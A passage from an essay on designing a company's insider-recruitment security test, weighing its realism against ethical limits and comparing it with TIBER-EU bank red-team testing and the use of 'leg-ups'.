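A security officer could object that this protocol prepares the company only for a single polite message that asks for nothing. Real recruiters keep trying, study a target's troubles, offer serious money and sometimes make threats. A company that does well on the test may wrongly conclude that it is safe from them.

The protocol cannot show how many staff would sell secrets, give in to blackmail or tell too much to someone who had become a friend. A good result shows only that people report a first contact, and the developer should make that clear to its directors. Staff who have practised only on polite messages may also fail to recognise a patient recruiter several weeks in. The developer can teach this openly, using real cases and volunteers who have agreed to the longer information test.

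Bank testing involves similar compromises, even though realism is its main purpose. TIBER-EU testers imitate specific criminal and state-backed attackers for at least 12 weeks, and may use false stories by email, by phone and in person. Yet the ECB tells banks to write contracts that forbid blackmail and "threatening or bribing employees", although real attackers use these methods.

The framework also lets a bank give the testers a "leg-up", meaning help past an obstacle. mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* describes a case in which the tested organisation installed a hidden tool that gave the testers a way in. They then completed the rest of the attack, and the security firm judged that this was worth some loss of realism. In the same way, the volunteer insider lets the developer skip the recruitment, which it cannot decently test, and test the defences that a recruited employee would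 have to get past.

The redesigned test is less realistic, but the developer can interpret the result because everyone receives the same message and nobody improvises. Staff also have less reason to fear the security team.

The limits on the script also help staff tell a real recruiter from a test. Under this protocol, the company writes only once and never asks for secrets or makes threats. So an employee who gets a second message, a question about confidential work or a threat knows it did not come from the company, unless she has volunteered for a longer test. A real recruiter cannot get far without doing one of these things. But this only works while the company keeps its word. If the security team secretly sends even one fake threat, the next employee who receives a real one may take it for a test.
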